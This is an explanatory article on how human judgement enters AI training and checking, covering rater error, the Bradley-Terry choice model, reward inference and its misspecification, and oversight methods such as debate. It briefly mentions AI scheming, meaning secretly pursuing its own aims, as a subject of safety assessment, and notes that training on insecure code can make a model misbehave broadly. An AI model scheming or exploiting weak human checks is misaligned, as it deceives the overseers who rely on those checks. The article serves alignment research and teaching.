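# Models of human judgement, values and over-trust in training and checking AI systems

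## Where human judgement enters the training and checking of AI

Developers use human judgement to train and check AI systems. People pick the better of two answers, write the principles that a system should follow, test a model before its release, and approve or stop what it does afterwards. The goal is alignment, which in the plainest sense means getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Nobody can directly observe what people want, so every method that learns from people contains a *human model*, an explicit or implicit assumption about how a person's values and beliefs produce the choices, ratings or approvals that the system learns from. The simplest human model is that people choose whatever is better. That is roughly true for many easy questions but badly wrong for some hard ones, and the same training run may rely on it for both.

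Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write that AI oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". Their paper, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how well 416 paid people could check AI outputs.

### One answer's way through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks an AI for a short program that counts the days between two dates, and the AI writes one that treats every fourth year as a leap year. The code is tidy, the comments are clear, and the count is right for nearly any pair of dates a person would think to try. But most century years, including 1900 and 2100, have no leap day, so the program counts one day too many for any span that crosses the end of February in either of those years. The error wouldn't affect someone planning a holiday, but it would affect an archive of parish registers or a 99-year lease signed today.

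The first person to see the program is a *rater*, someone whose comparisons or scores of AI outputs serve as training data. The rater has to say whether it is better than a second program, which is longer, includes the century rule and is explained less clearly. (Shi and colleagues recruited raters from an online platform and paid them $15 for an estimated hour, which gives some idea of the time available per item.) The rater reads both programs, perhaps tests them with a birthday and today's date, sees that both give the right answer, and chooses the first because it is tidier. Training on this choice assumes that it reflects quality, but here it reflects only as much of the quality as a few minutes' reading could reveal.

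Developers then fit a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how highly raters would rate an output, to many such comparisons. They need one because people are far too slow and expensive to score every attempt an AI makes in training. Fitting the reward model requires a more detailed human model. The standard one is a formula that assumes the rater has a fixed score for every output and departs from it at random. Random errors average out over thousands of comparisons, but raters who don't know the century rule all err in the same direction, so the reward model treats their error as a preference for programs of that kind.

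In the next stage the AI produces attempts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the AI towards whatever scored well. In this way, a rater's hurried judgements can become regular behaviour in the AI. The whole process, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), assumes that the reward model's predictions match what people want, even on outputs no rater has seen and even as training pushes the AI towards the highest scores it can find.

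Finally, people check the result. Evaluators test the model before release, programmers look over its code before they use it, and supervisors watch it at work. These checks depend on the checker being able to see the failure, looking for long enough, and not simply deferring to the machine. *Automation bias*, people's tendency to accept automated output and to discount or fail to seek evidence against it, makes the last condition doubtful. The evaluator will also probably try the same sort of birthdays as the rater did. If the error got through the comparison because people do not think of 1900, it has a fair chance of getting through the test for the same reason.

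Some developers reduce the role of people by letting another AI do part of the rating, or by training the system on a written list of principles, as in constitutional AI. These methods still depend on a model of human judgement, because somebody has to write a principle such as "prefer correct, readable code" and decide whether the AI applies it well. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a sceptical paper, treats reward models, preference data and written principles alike as proxies that may miss what people intended. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users prefer fluent, agreeable and confident outputs even when these make them less sceptical, so their preferences are a poor guide to whether oversight is working. It adds that the move to AI feedback further weakens people's ability to correct the system.

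### What a person values, judges and reports

The rater's click on the tidy program conflates what the rater *values* (a program that counts correctly and that a colleague can read), what the rater *judges* (that this program counts correctly) and what the rater *reports* (that the tidy one is better). In this example, the values are fine and the report is honest, but the judgement is false.

Other raters could easily choose the same program for different reasons, and the reward model would receive the same data point. A second rater knows the century rule for leap years but thinks readable code matters more for this user than a date in 1900, so they choose the tidy program without believing anything false. A third suspects a problem with the leap years but chooses it anyway, because their shift is nearly over and raters aren't paid for raising suspicions.

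The difference matters because each rater needs a different remedy. More time, or a tool that runs the program on odd dates, would have helped the first. Neither would have made a difference to the second, who disagrees with the archive about what the program is for. The third needs better pay or shorter shifts. A developer who sees only the raters' clicks cannot tell which remedy is needed.

Two recent theoretical preprints, each by a single author, draw similar distinctions. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats judgement as limited by a person's mental resources and feedback as a constrained channel. *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) traces persistent errors in language models to noise in people's annotations, subjective preferences and the limits of what natural language can express. It argues that these problems come from the supervision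 and not from the size of the model. The distinction between values, judgements and reports does not depend on either preprint. It explains why not everything that goes wrong in human feedback should be called "noise".

### When the rater cannot tell

A patient person with a calendar could find the leap-year error, but much of what AI systems now write is too hard for such a person to check. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), gives the example of code whose judges cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. *Scalable oversight* is the general name for methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge reliably unaided. These methods usually break a hard question into easier ones that people can be trusted to answer. This works for the date program, where a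 second AI can point to the line about leap years and ask whether 1900 had a 29 February, and the rater can look up the answer. Another proposal is debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge.

These methods also include a model of the human judge, who no longer has to be right about the whole answer but does have to be right about the pieces. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) observes that current protocols assume a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, and questions whether this holds for open-ended research. For example, one subtask of a safety assessment might be to judge how much a particular experiment tells us about whether an AI is scheming, that is, secretly pursuing its own aims. Experts may disagree even about this, and if the judge gets it wrong, every conclusion that depends on the experiment may be unsound. Splitting up the task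 still helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper acknowledges that it is an open question whether this is true of the research that matters most to alignment.

### Why social scientists came in

If so much rides on people, somebody ought to study the people. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, made this case while both were at OpenAI. Their argument starts from the premise that human values, in full detail, are too complex to write down as rules. So developers ask people a large number of questions, train a model on the answers, and optimise the AI against that model. If people answered reliably and accurately, all the remaining uncertainty would lie in the machine learning. They don't, for four reasons:

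- People have cognitive and ethical biases, and a direct question mostly gets a fast, heuristic answer.
- They lack knowledge. Whether an injury amounts to malpractice may take both medicine and law to settle.
- Some questions need more computation than a human head can do, such as designing the best transit system.
- The correct answer may be local. In a trust game, where one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return, what counts as a proper return varies between communities. Asking earlier players how much one *should* return may reveal the norm where asking how much most people *do* return would not.

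The date program is mainly a case of the second. But Irving and Askell point out that even an ordinary question about which answer is "better" mixes fact with value. An AI trained only on people's answers might not distinguish what is true from what people say is best.

They suggest that the right answer is the one a person would give with their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge to hand and unlimited time to think, a state that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They were wary of this definition, and cite Sugden's warning against picturing a human being as a perfectly rational creature inside an error-prone psychological shell. The problem matters well beyond their paper, because any method that corrects for human error needs a right answer to correct towards. The leap-year example plainly has one, but when a person has no settled view on a question, removing the errors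 might leave no answer at all.

Irving and Askell thought that only experiments could resolve such matters. Language models in 2019 could not sustain a serious argument, so the two researchers proposed using people instead, with two human debaters arguing before a human judge. In one of their informal trials, the debaters argued about a point of theoretical computer science before a layperson, who sided with the dishonest debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, but the honest debater never learned what the judge was thinking and so did not correct this simple mistake. In a later trial, the judge could ask questions throughout. The trials involved no machine learning, but they exposed a flaw that would have ruined a training method built on the first format.

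Irving and Askell had grounds for optimism. Most social science aims to describe people as they are, whereas a developer can train raters, select good ones, or stop asking questions that people answer badly. They hoped to find "superjudges", modelled on the superforecasters, amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock found to predict world events better than many professionals. Their main worry was that a method that does not work would pass an experiment. Honest debaters might win, for instance, only because human volunteers are bad at lying. They also could not rule out that the work would require thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions of short interactions. They used OpenAI's announcement of the paper to advertise full-time jobs for social scientists.

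### Five bottlenecks

Irving later became Chief Scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and in October 2025 gave the keynote *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment* at a conference that the Institute helped to organise for experts from other fields. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) puts the Institute's alignment research fund at £27 million, with first grants to 60 projects across eight countries. The fund covers alignment research in general, so these figures don't show how much goes to the study of raters.

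He is also one of the authors of the successor to the 2019 paper. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that human judgements are critical at every stage, from curating data and learning from preferences to auditing systems and overseeing them at work, while the cognitive and social properties of those judgements remain "strikingly under-examined". The situation has turned round since 2019. Then the machines were too weak for the experiments, and people had to stand in for them. Now AI agents complete software projects that would take a person hours of hard thinking, and the people who supervise them are the scarce part. Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision. On the date program they might look like this:

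- **Biased and context-sensitive judgement.** Beside a messy rival the tidy program wins at a glance. Beside one that is just as tidy but has an extra line about centuries, the same rater might stop and ask what the line is for.
- **Plural and contested values.** The archive needs 1900 to be right; a small firm wants code that its staff can read. Neither is making a mistake.
- **Limited attention and throughput.** The AI can write a great many programs while a person checks one.
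- **Limited counterfactual reasoning.** Nothing on the screen is wrong. To find the fault, the rater has to imagine an input that nobody has typed in and work out what would happen.
- **Expertise-limited verification.** A rater who cannot read code, or has never heard of the century rule, gains little from another ten minutes.

The second item, disagreement about values, differs from the others, which are obstacles between a person's values and a sound judgement that better tools or training could in principle reduce. Disagreement about values is not a defect in supervision, and more skilful raters may just disagree more precisely. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal from an overlapping group (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues), goes further and denies that human values are an observable, coherent or unchanging target. It also asks what feedback signals measure,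 given decades of psychological findings that irrelevant alternatives shift people's choices and that people often stop at the first acceptable option.

The 2026 paper's claim that alignment is "largely" a human problem is easier to accept if it means that the human side has been neglected than if it means that most of the difficulty lies there. Even perfect raters would leave many problems unsolved. The workshop proposal itself notes that training an AI on examples of insecure code can make it misbehave broadly in unrelated settings, which can happen without any mistake by a rater. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* stresses a different obstacle, that proving even simple properties of some AI models quickly becomes computationally intractable.

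### Systematic error

The Institute's agenda turns part of this into research questions under the heading "systematic human error". It assumes that the AI knows more about the task than the raters do, that any AI helpers the raters have are also weaker than the AI being trained, and that outputs have a quality that is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it at the time. The last assumption fits the date program well, but it excludes the second bottleneck, because for contested values there may be no such quality to know.

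Hiring more raters helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong, so it can't correct a systematic error that most of them share. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of picking the better program, the majority picks it about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, because most people have never heard of the century rule for leap years, the majority is right about 2% of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell brought up in 2019.

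UK AISI lists several alternatives, all as open questions. Developers could weight ratings by the raters' confidence, give raters more time but collect fewer ratings, let them question the AI, or let them talk to one another before they decide. The date program suggests that these will not work equally well. Someone who has never heard of the century rule has no reason to feel unsure, while someone who half remembers it does, so weighting by confidence could give more weight to raters who know less. Discussion looks more promising here, because one rater who knows that 1900 had no leap day can tell the hundred others who would outvote them.

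## The choice model that turns comparisons into rewards

A click records only that a rater preferred the tidy date program to the correct one, but training needs a score for each program. To get from clicks to scores, developers assume that the rater attaches a reward r(A) to every output A and usually, though not always, picks the output with the higher reward. The standard formula is

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

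The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers come close to 100%, and large negative ones come close to 0%. The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how reliably the rater picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and when β is large the rater picks that option almost every time. People who train language models mostly call this the Bradley-Terry model. Roboticists usually call it Boltzmann rationality, because the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann used an expression of the same form for the energies of molecules.

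Only the gap between two rewards matters, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. (Papers on RLHF often use β for a second quantity as well, which sets how hard training pushes the AI towards high rewards and away from its starting behaviour. That β has nothing to do with the rater.)

### Where the formula comes from

The idea dates from Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which set out to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. Thurstone started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens repeatedly does not always give the same answer. He inferred that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a most common value. The further apart two specimens are in quality, the less often these fluctuations reverse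 their order, so the proportion of reversals measures the distance between them. The method depends on the judge's inconsistency, because a judge who always gave the same answer would reveal only which specimen was better and not by how much.

Thurstone took the fluctuations to follow the normal bell curve. In the simplest version of his law, which he called Case V, they are also equally large for every specimen. The logistic formula comes from the same picture with a different curve. Write the rater's impression of A at the moment of choice as r(A) + ε_A and the impression of B as r(B) + ε_B, where the two ε's are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, with spread τ. One way to make such a draw is to take a random waiting time Y that averages 1, of the kind that describes radioactive decay, and set ε = −τ log Y. The rater picks A when

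r(A) − τ log Y_A > r(B) − τ log Y_B.

Dividing by τ and taking exponentials turns this into

Y_A / e^(r(A)/τ) < Y_B / e^(r(B)/τ).

Both sides are again random waiting times, so the choice has become a race between two alarm clocks, in which A's clock goes off at rate e^(r(A)/τ) and B's at rate e^(r(B)/τ). The chance that A's clock goes off first is its own rate divided by the sum of the two:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r(A)/τ) / (e^(r(A)/τ) + e^(r(B)/τ)).

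Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives the logistic formula, with β = 1/τ. Less noise in the rater's impressions means a higher β.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a proof along these lines and credits the result to Holman and Marley. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) mentions a similar 1967 proof by Thompson and Singh. Recent work on language models still starts from the same noise. For example, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) adds a Gumbel term to each annotator's utility and derives the Bradley-Terry probability from it.

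Others reached the formula without any theory of noise. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo gave every chess player in a tournament a strength, and set a player's chance of winning a game to that player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently proposed the same model in 1952. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes their advice to take logarithms of the strengths, which puts them on a linear scale. In the modern formula, a reward is the logarithm of a strength. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce assumed that the relative odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer, and showed that the choice probabilities must then have this form.

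Economists gave the random term another meaning. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978) describes a consumer who considers every dwelling and picks the best one without error. The random term stands for whatever the researcher has not observed, such as the light in the kitchen or a cousin living nearby. On Thurstone's reading, a rater who picks the lower-reward answer has had a momentary lapse, whereas on McFadden's the rater may have had a good reason that nobody recorded. Both readings apply the same formula to the same choices, so a good fit does not show that the remaining disagreement is error.

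There is also little evidence that raters' noise has this shape. Suppose that 73% of choices favour A over B and 73% favour B over C. The logistic formula then predicts that 88% will favour A over C, and Thurstone's Case V predicts 89%. A third theory, in which an option counts only once the chooser's excitement passes that option's threshold, predicts about 85%. Telling these apart would take a large and careful experiment, and Yellott notes that all three fitted much of the published data on paired choices very well. Developers use the logistic formula because it is convenient, and they lose little by doing so when raters compare two options at a time.

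### Fitting the rewards

A reward model for text is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it produces one number for a prompt and a response instead of predicting the next word. Training adjusts it until the choices that raters made look as probable as possible under the formula. In the standard version, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out, β is 1 and each comparison contributes a loss of

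log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))).

If the reward model scores the chosen program 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, it is 0.69, and if the chosen program is 2 points below, it is 2.13. Training lowers the sum of these losses over the dataset.

The loss also determines how hard each comparison pulls on the scores. The pull is 1 minus the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice, so it is 0.12 for the pair with the right order and a gap of 2, 0.5 for the tied pair, and 0.88 for the pair in the wrong order. By this formula, the pull is largest where the reward model confidently disagrees with the rater, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes it as largest where the two scores are similar. A large pull is useful when the rater is right, but it also means that a careless click on an easy pair pulls harder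 than a careful one, because the formula assigns such mistakes a very low probability.

When many raters compare the same pair, the score gap that minimises the loss is the log of the ratio of their votes. If 73 of 100 raters choose the tidy program, its score should be log(73/27), or almost exactly 1 point, above the other program's. If 88 choose it, the best gap is about 2. If all 100 do, no finite gap is best, because a larger gap always lowers the loss, so something other than the data has to stop the gap from growing.

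Scoring many items also requires comparisons that link them. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the classical condition for a fixed list of items, that the comparisons must form a strongly connected network, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Reward models avoid part of this requirement because they estimate one function of the text instead of a separate score for each response, so what they learn from one pair carries over to similar ones. But if raters compare programs only with programs and poems only with poems, the data don't determine how a good program compares with a good poem.

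### Reliability and scale

With β = 1, a reward gap of 1 gives 73% agreement and a gap of 2 gives 88%. With β = 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 73%. A dataset in which 73% of raters prefer the tidy program therefore fits either a fairly reliable rater who sees a small difference or a less reliable one who sees a difference twice as large. More data will not distinguish the two, because the formula contains only the product of β and the gap.

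The usual solution is to fix one of them by convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry from a more general model partly by setting the spread of the noise to 1. Thurstone did much the same by making the size of the fluctuations his unit of measurement. If the noise is equally large everywhere, this is as harmless as choosing between metres and feet. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he works through a case where some specimens fluctuate more than others. Observers would notice two gaps equally often, 71% of the time, even though one is only two-thirds the size of the other.

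In the date program example, suppose raters care more about correct dates than about layout, but can see layout at a glance and mostly don't know the rule for century years. When two programs differ only in layout, 73% of raters choose the tidier one, and when they differ only in the century rule, 55% choose the correct one. Fitting both results with a single β produces a reward gap of 1.0 for layout and 0.2 for the century rule, so the reward model gives layout five times as much weight as correct dates. The fit makes the raters' difficulty in seeing the error look like indifference to it. To correct this, a developer would need information beyond the comparisons, such as how well the same raters do on questions with known answers.

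### From comparisons to off switches

People reveal what they want in many ways besides comparing two outputs. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that one formula can cover most of them, if one treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody ever laid the options out. The probability of choosing option c from a set C is

P(c) = e^(β·r(c)) / (the sum of e^(β·r(c′)) over every option c′ in C).

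With two options, this is the logistic formula. To apply it to each kind of human behaviour, we also have to specify which options the person had and what robot behaviour each option stands for. Jeon and colleagues call the link from options to robot behaviour the *grounding*. It is needed because a reward function scores what a robot does, so it can't directly score a person's shove or sentence.

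| What the person does | Assumed options | Robot behaviour that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two motions | The two motions shown | The motion picked |
| Demonstrates the task | Every motion the person could have shown | The motion shown |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned motion, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot, as opposed to finishing the planned motion |
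| Rewards or punishes | Reward or punishment | For reward, what the robot did; for punishment, what the person had expected |

A robot can learn a lot about people's preferences from one press of its off switch. Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug and assigns equal probability to people minding and not minding. If people mind, crossing is worth −3. If they don't, it is worth +2. Stopping is worth −1 either way, because the job remains undone. With β = 1, a person who minds would press the switch 88% of the time, and a person who doesn't would press it about 5% of the time. If someone presses it, the probability that people mind rises from 50% to 95%. The press stops the robot and also teaches it something about rugs that it can use later.

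Demonstrations carry more information still, because the person chooses one motion over every other possible one. Jeon and colleagues tested this in simulated grid worlds and found that demonstrations were the most informative early on, while comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. However, their simulated person never made a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of feedback is more robust to human error.

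The model's weak point is that the designer has to guess which options the person was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can lead to worse conclusions about the reward. For example, if someone demonstrates a slow route because their arm can't reach far enough for the fast ones, but the designer has included the fast ones among their options, they will seem to prefer slow routes. A comparison on a screen avoids this problem because the designer knows which two options the person was shown.

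Jeon and colleagues also justify the formula without relying on Gumbel noise. They assume only that a person falls short of the best available reward by some average amount, as in Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for what is good enough. Of all the patterns of choice with that average shortfall, the formula describes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that builds in the least additional information. For two options with a gap of 1, choosing the worse one 27% of the time gives an average shortfall of 0.27, which corresponds to β = 1. This is a good argument for someone who knows nothing else about the chooser, but developers often know more, for instance that most people have never heard of the century rule, and the formula leaves that information out.

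### What the formula assumes, and why people still use it

Anyone who fits rewards in this way accepts four assumptions about the rater:

- The reward is stable. It exists before anyone asks, and it is the same next to a messy rival as next to a neat one. Thurstone was more careful than many of his successors: he called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct", and the full version of his law has a term for the influence of one specimen on the impression of the other.
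- Errors are noise and not bias. As long as β is positive, the formula gives the option with the higher reward more than half of the choices. It has no room for a crowd of raters of whom only 40% pick the correct program. Given such a crowd, the reward model will conclude that the correct program is worth 0.4 points less than the faulty one.
- One β fits everyone. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, observe that developers typically keep β constant across all raters and comparisons, and propose to vary it instead. Standard practice also gives all raters the same reward function, so that, as Halpern and colleagues put it, annotators are interchangeable and their conflicts count as noise around a common truth.
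- Irrelevant alternatives make no difference. This is Luce's requirement on the odds between two options.

McFadden found the last of these implausible where some options resemble each other. If one community has a single dwelling and another has two nearly identical ones, all equally attractive, the formula gives each dwelling a third of the choices. But people who treat the two similar dwellings as one option would choose between the communities first, so the single dwelling would get half the choices and the others a quarter each. Raters who see only two outputs at a time don't face this exact problem. It is more serious for demonstrations, where the options may include a thousand trivial variations on one route and only a few on another. The formula then predicts that people will mostly take the first route, even if they like both equally.

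Breitmoser (2018), in *The axiomatic foundation of logit*, shows that the logit formula follows from a short list of conditions. Two of these conditions are that the way options are presented does not affect choices, and that changing the value of a third option does not affect the relative odds of the other two. His review of the behavioural evidence suggests that people in typical experiments violate both.

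The formula is still used despite all this, partly because it is simple. It needs one number per output, and a computer can calculate its probabilities directly. The loss is also convex when the reward is linear in its parameters, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. This still matters in robotics. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), for example, scores the movements of a robot arm by a weighted sum of features such as its distance from a person and from a laptop, so only the weights have to be learned. A reward model built on a large language model is far from linear in its parameters, so the guarantee does not hold, although training tends to work well enough in practice.

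The best reason to keep the choice model is that random errors average out. With 100 raters, the estimate of a true gap of 1 has a standard error of about 0.23. With 10,000 it is about 0.02, and each rater's 27% chance of choosing the worse program hardly matters. But if most raters share an error, adding raters gives an equally precise estimate of the wrong value.

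## What follows when the model of the human is wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a developer can't infer both what raters value and how they go wrong from behaviour alone, however much of it the developer collects. So if raters share an error, the developer can't correct it just by estimating it from the same data as their values.

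Armstrong and Mindermann study *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a reward function from the way someone acts. They model a person as two parts, a reward function R and a *planner* p. R gives the worth of every action in every situation. The planner turns R into behaviour, and includes the person's biases, false beliefs and lapses. The person's behaviour, π, is a complete list of what they would do in each situation, and a pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows all of π from the start, so watching the person for longer could not reveal anything more.

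Suppose that someone takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. At least four pairs fit, and they disagree about what a robot should do for this person:

| What the person values | How the person decides | Should a robot put up an awning when it rains? |
|---|---|---|
| Being dry, and having free hands on dry days | Picks the best option | Yes |
| Being wet, and having full hands on dry days | Picks the worst option | No |
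| Nothing | Takes an umbrella in the rain, whatever they value | It makes no difference |
| The acts themselves: umbrella in the rain, none when dry | Picks the best option | It makes no difference |

In general, for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and outputs π, like the one in the third row, so no behaviour can rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a robot does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make the robot's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible.

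Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless, such as not knowing whether to add ten to every score. Other kinds disappear if the observer can watch a rational person in enough different environments. This kind can remain even then, because a perverse pair can fit the person's behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann compare it to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is".

### Simplicity does not pick out the right pair

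Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a curve to data, because infinitely many curves pass through the same points, and they choose a simple one. Preferring simple pairs doesn't rule out the perverse ones, because they aren't complicated if complexity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes them.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces π has a million characters, and the instruction "apply this planner to this reward" has 50. Any pair that fits must then have at least 999,950 characters, because adding the instruction would turn it into a program for π. The pair in the third row consists of that program plus perhaps 50 characters for "do this whatever the reward" and "the reward is zero", so it is at most 100 characters longer than the shortest pair that fits.

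The opposite of the right pair is just as easy to write. Take the right pair, put a minus sign in front of the reward, and put another inside the planner. The signs cancel, the behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. (Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could rig a language in which the right pair is the single character "0". The result holds for languages in which operations like these are short, as they are in ordinary ones.)

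Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the right pair is much longer than the minimum, though they offer this as a conjecture. The right pair would have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, shifts what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity fails even without this conjecture, because the right reward and its opposite are almost equally simple.

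Other measures of simplicity do no better. Penalising programs that run slowly doesn't help, since the pair in the third row runs about as fast as π. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the last two rows of the table, but it would keep the opposite pair, which adds one minus sign to the planner and one to the reward.

### Assumptions that get round the result

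What an observer needs, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, is *normative assumptions*: beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, which no amount of observation can supply. Three are enough for the umbrella:

- People rarely aim for what they like least, which removes the second row.
- They would act differently if they wanted something different, which removes the third.
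- They care about outcomes such as being dry, and not only about the acts themselves, which removes the fourth.

Hardly anyone would dispute these assumptions, and sharing such assumptions is how people can infer what others want despite the theorem.

Cases with several reasonable explanations are harder. The rater who chose the tidy date program may value tidiness above correct dates, or may value correct dates but not know the century rule. Both explanations satisfy all three assumptions. A quiz on leap years would help, but quiz answers are also behaviour, so using them requires assuming that people try to answer correctly. This assumption is much safer than the one it replaces, that raters choose whichever program is better.

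Another possible solution is to look at how a person decides as well as what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a full house at poker and has to call or fold against Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If she calls after working out the odds from the cards, she expects to win and wants the money. If she calls after judging her chances from Bob's confident manner, she expects to lose and wants to flatter him. The same call fits two opposite rewards, and we can distinguish them if we know how she reasoned. With a real brain, though, someone would first have to establish which activity represents "the odds from the cards", and that again takes assumptions.

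### How much error a model can stand

Any set of assumptions about how people behave will be somewhat wrong, and this mismatch between the assumed model and actual behaviour is called *misspecification*. Some misspecification is harmless. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if a person follows the standard choice formula with a single β, a robot that fits their rewards by maximum likelihood will act the same whatever β it assumes. A wrong β multiplies every estimated reward by the same factor, so the best action doesn't change.

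*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses more generally which mistakes leave the inferred reward usable, meaning, for example, that the best behaviour under the inferred reward is also the best under the true one. A model that assumes perfect rationality is not robust to any misspecification, while the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds. But none of the standard models is robust to a mistake about the transition function (which outcomes follow from which actions) or the discount factor (how much less a reward counts for each step of delay).

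Suppose someone pays £1 for a raffle ticket because they think it has a 1 in 5 chance of winning, when the real chance is 1 in 100. Their choice shows the prize is worth more than £5 to them. A developer who assumes the buyer knows the real odds will conclude it is worth more than £100, and a robot trained on this conclusion might spend £80 to get the prize for them.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) links this fragility to the fact that people with different values can behave the same way. If an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, a person who values X at 2 and Y at 0 will act just like one who values X at 0 and Y at 2, because the action is worth 1 to both. If the odds are really 9 to 1 in favour of X, the action is worth 1.8 to the first person and 0.2 to the second. Any human model that treats two such people alike will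 therefore fail when it has the odds wrong. A model with the wrong discount factor fails for a similar reason. Behaviour can't reveal bonuses that a person gains on entering a situation and loses on leaving it, but such bonuses cancel out only at one particular discount factor.

Under these theorems, a model fails if a mistake changes the best behaviour at all, though a developer might accept a small error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied the size of the errors and found that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

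### A worst case and a better case

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic, though they start with a theorem that looks just as bad. The theorem covers continuous actions, such as how far a driver turns a steering wheel. For any dataset and any assumed human model, they construct a true human whose difference from the model is arbitrarily small, but the squared error in the inferred reward is still more than half its largest possible value.

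The construction gives the human an odd preference for exactly the actions in the dataset. A driver who turned the wheel 14.2 degrees, for example, likes 14.2 degrees for its own sake. This preference covers such a narrow range of angles that it hardly affects the overall difference between the driver and the developer's model. The developer mistakes the turn for evidence about where the driver wants to go, though it reflects only the quirk. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist, which seems plausible.

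They then prove a bound for better-behaved people:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the person's true choices and the choices the model predicts. It is averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant c measures how strongly the evidence counts against wrong rewards. If a better human model halves D, the bound halves too.

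The bound requires, roughly, that an action which becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises doesn't become attractive again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues found that this condition fails in a grid of nine squares, where moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also apply the bound to people with false beliefs about transitions or a distorted discount factor, the two mistakes that no standard model tolerates. This result is consistent with the negative theorems because it assumes that enough data would single out one true reward, which sets aside the ambiguity behind those theorems, and because it limits the size of the error instead of requiring that the best behaviour stay the same. But the guarantee can be extremely weak. In their grid worlds, with five actions, a discount factor of 0.98 and a top reward of 3, the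 formula for false beliefs multiplies the error in the transition probabilities by 75,000.

Their experiments are therefore more informative than the constants. Simulated people crossed grids containing lava, a nearby stopping point worth 1 and a distant goal worth 3. They underestimated how often they would slip or how much the future mattered. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily, without jumps, as the error in the human model grew. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The estimate of the pad's location improved as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards these players' real habits.

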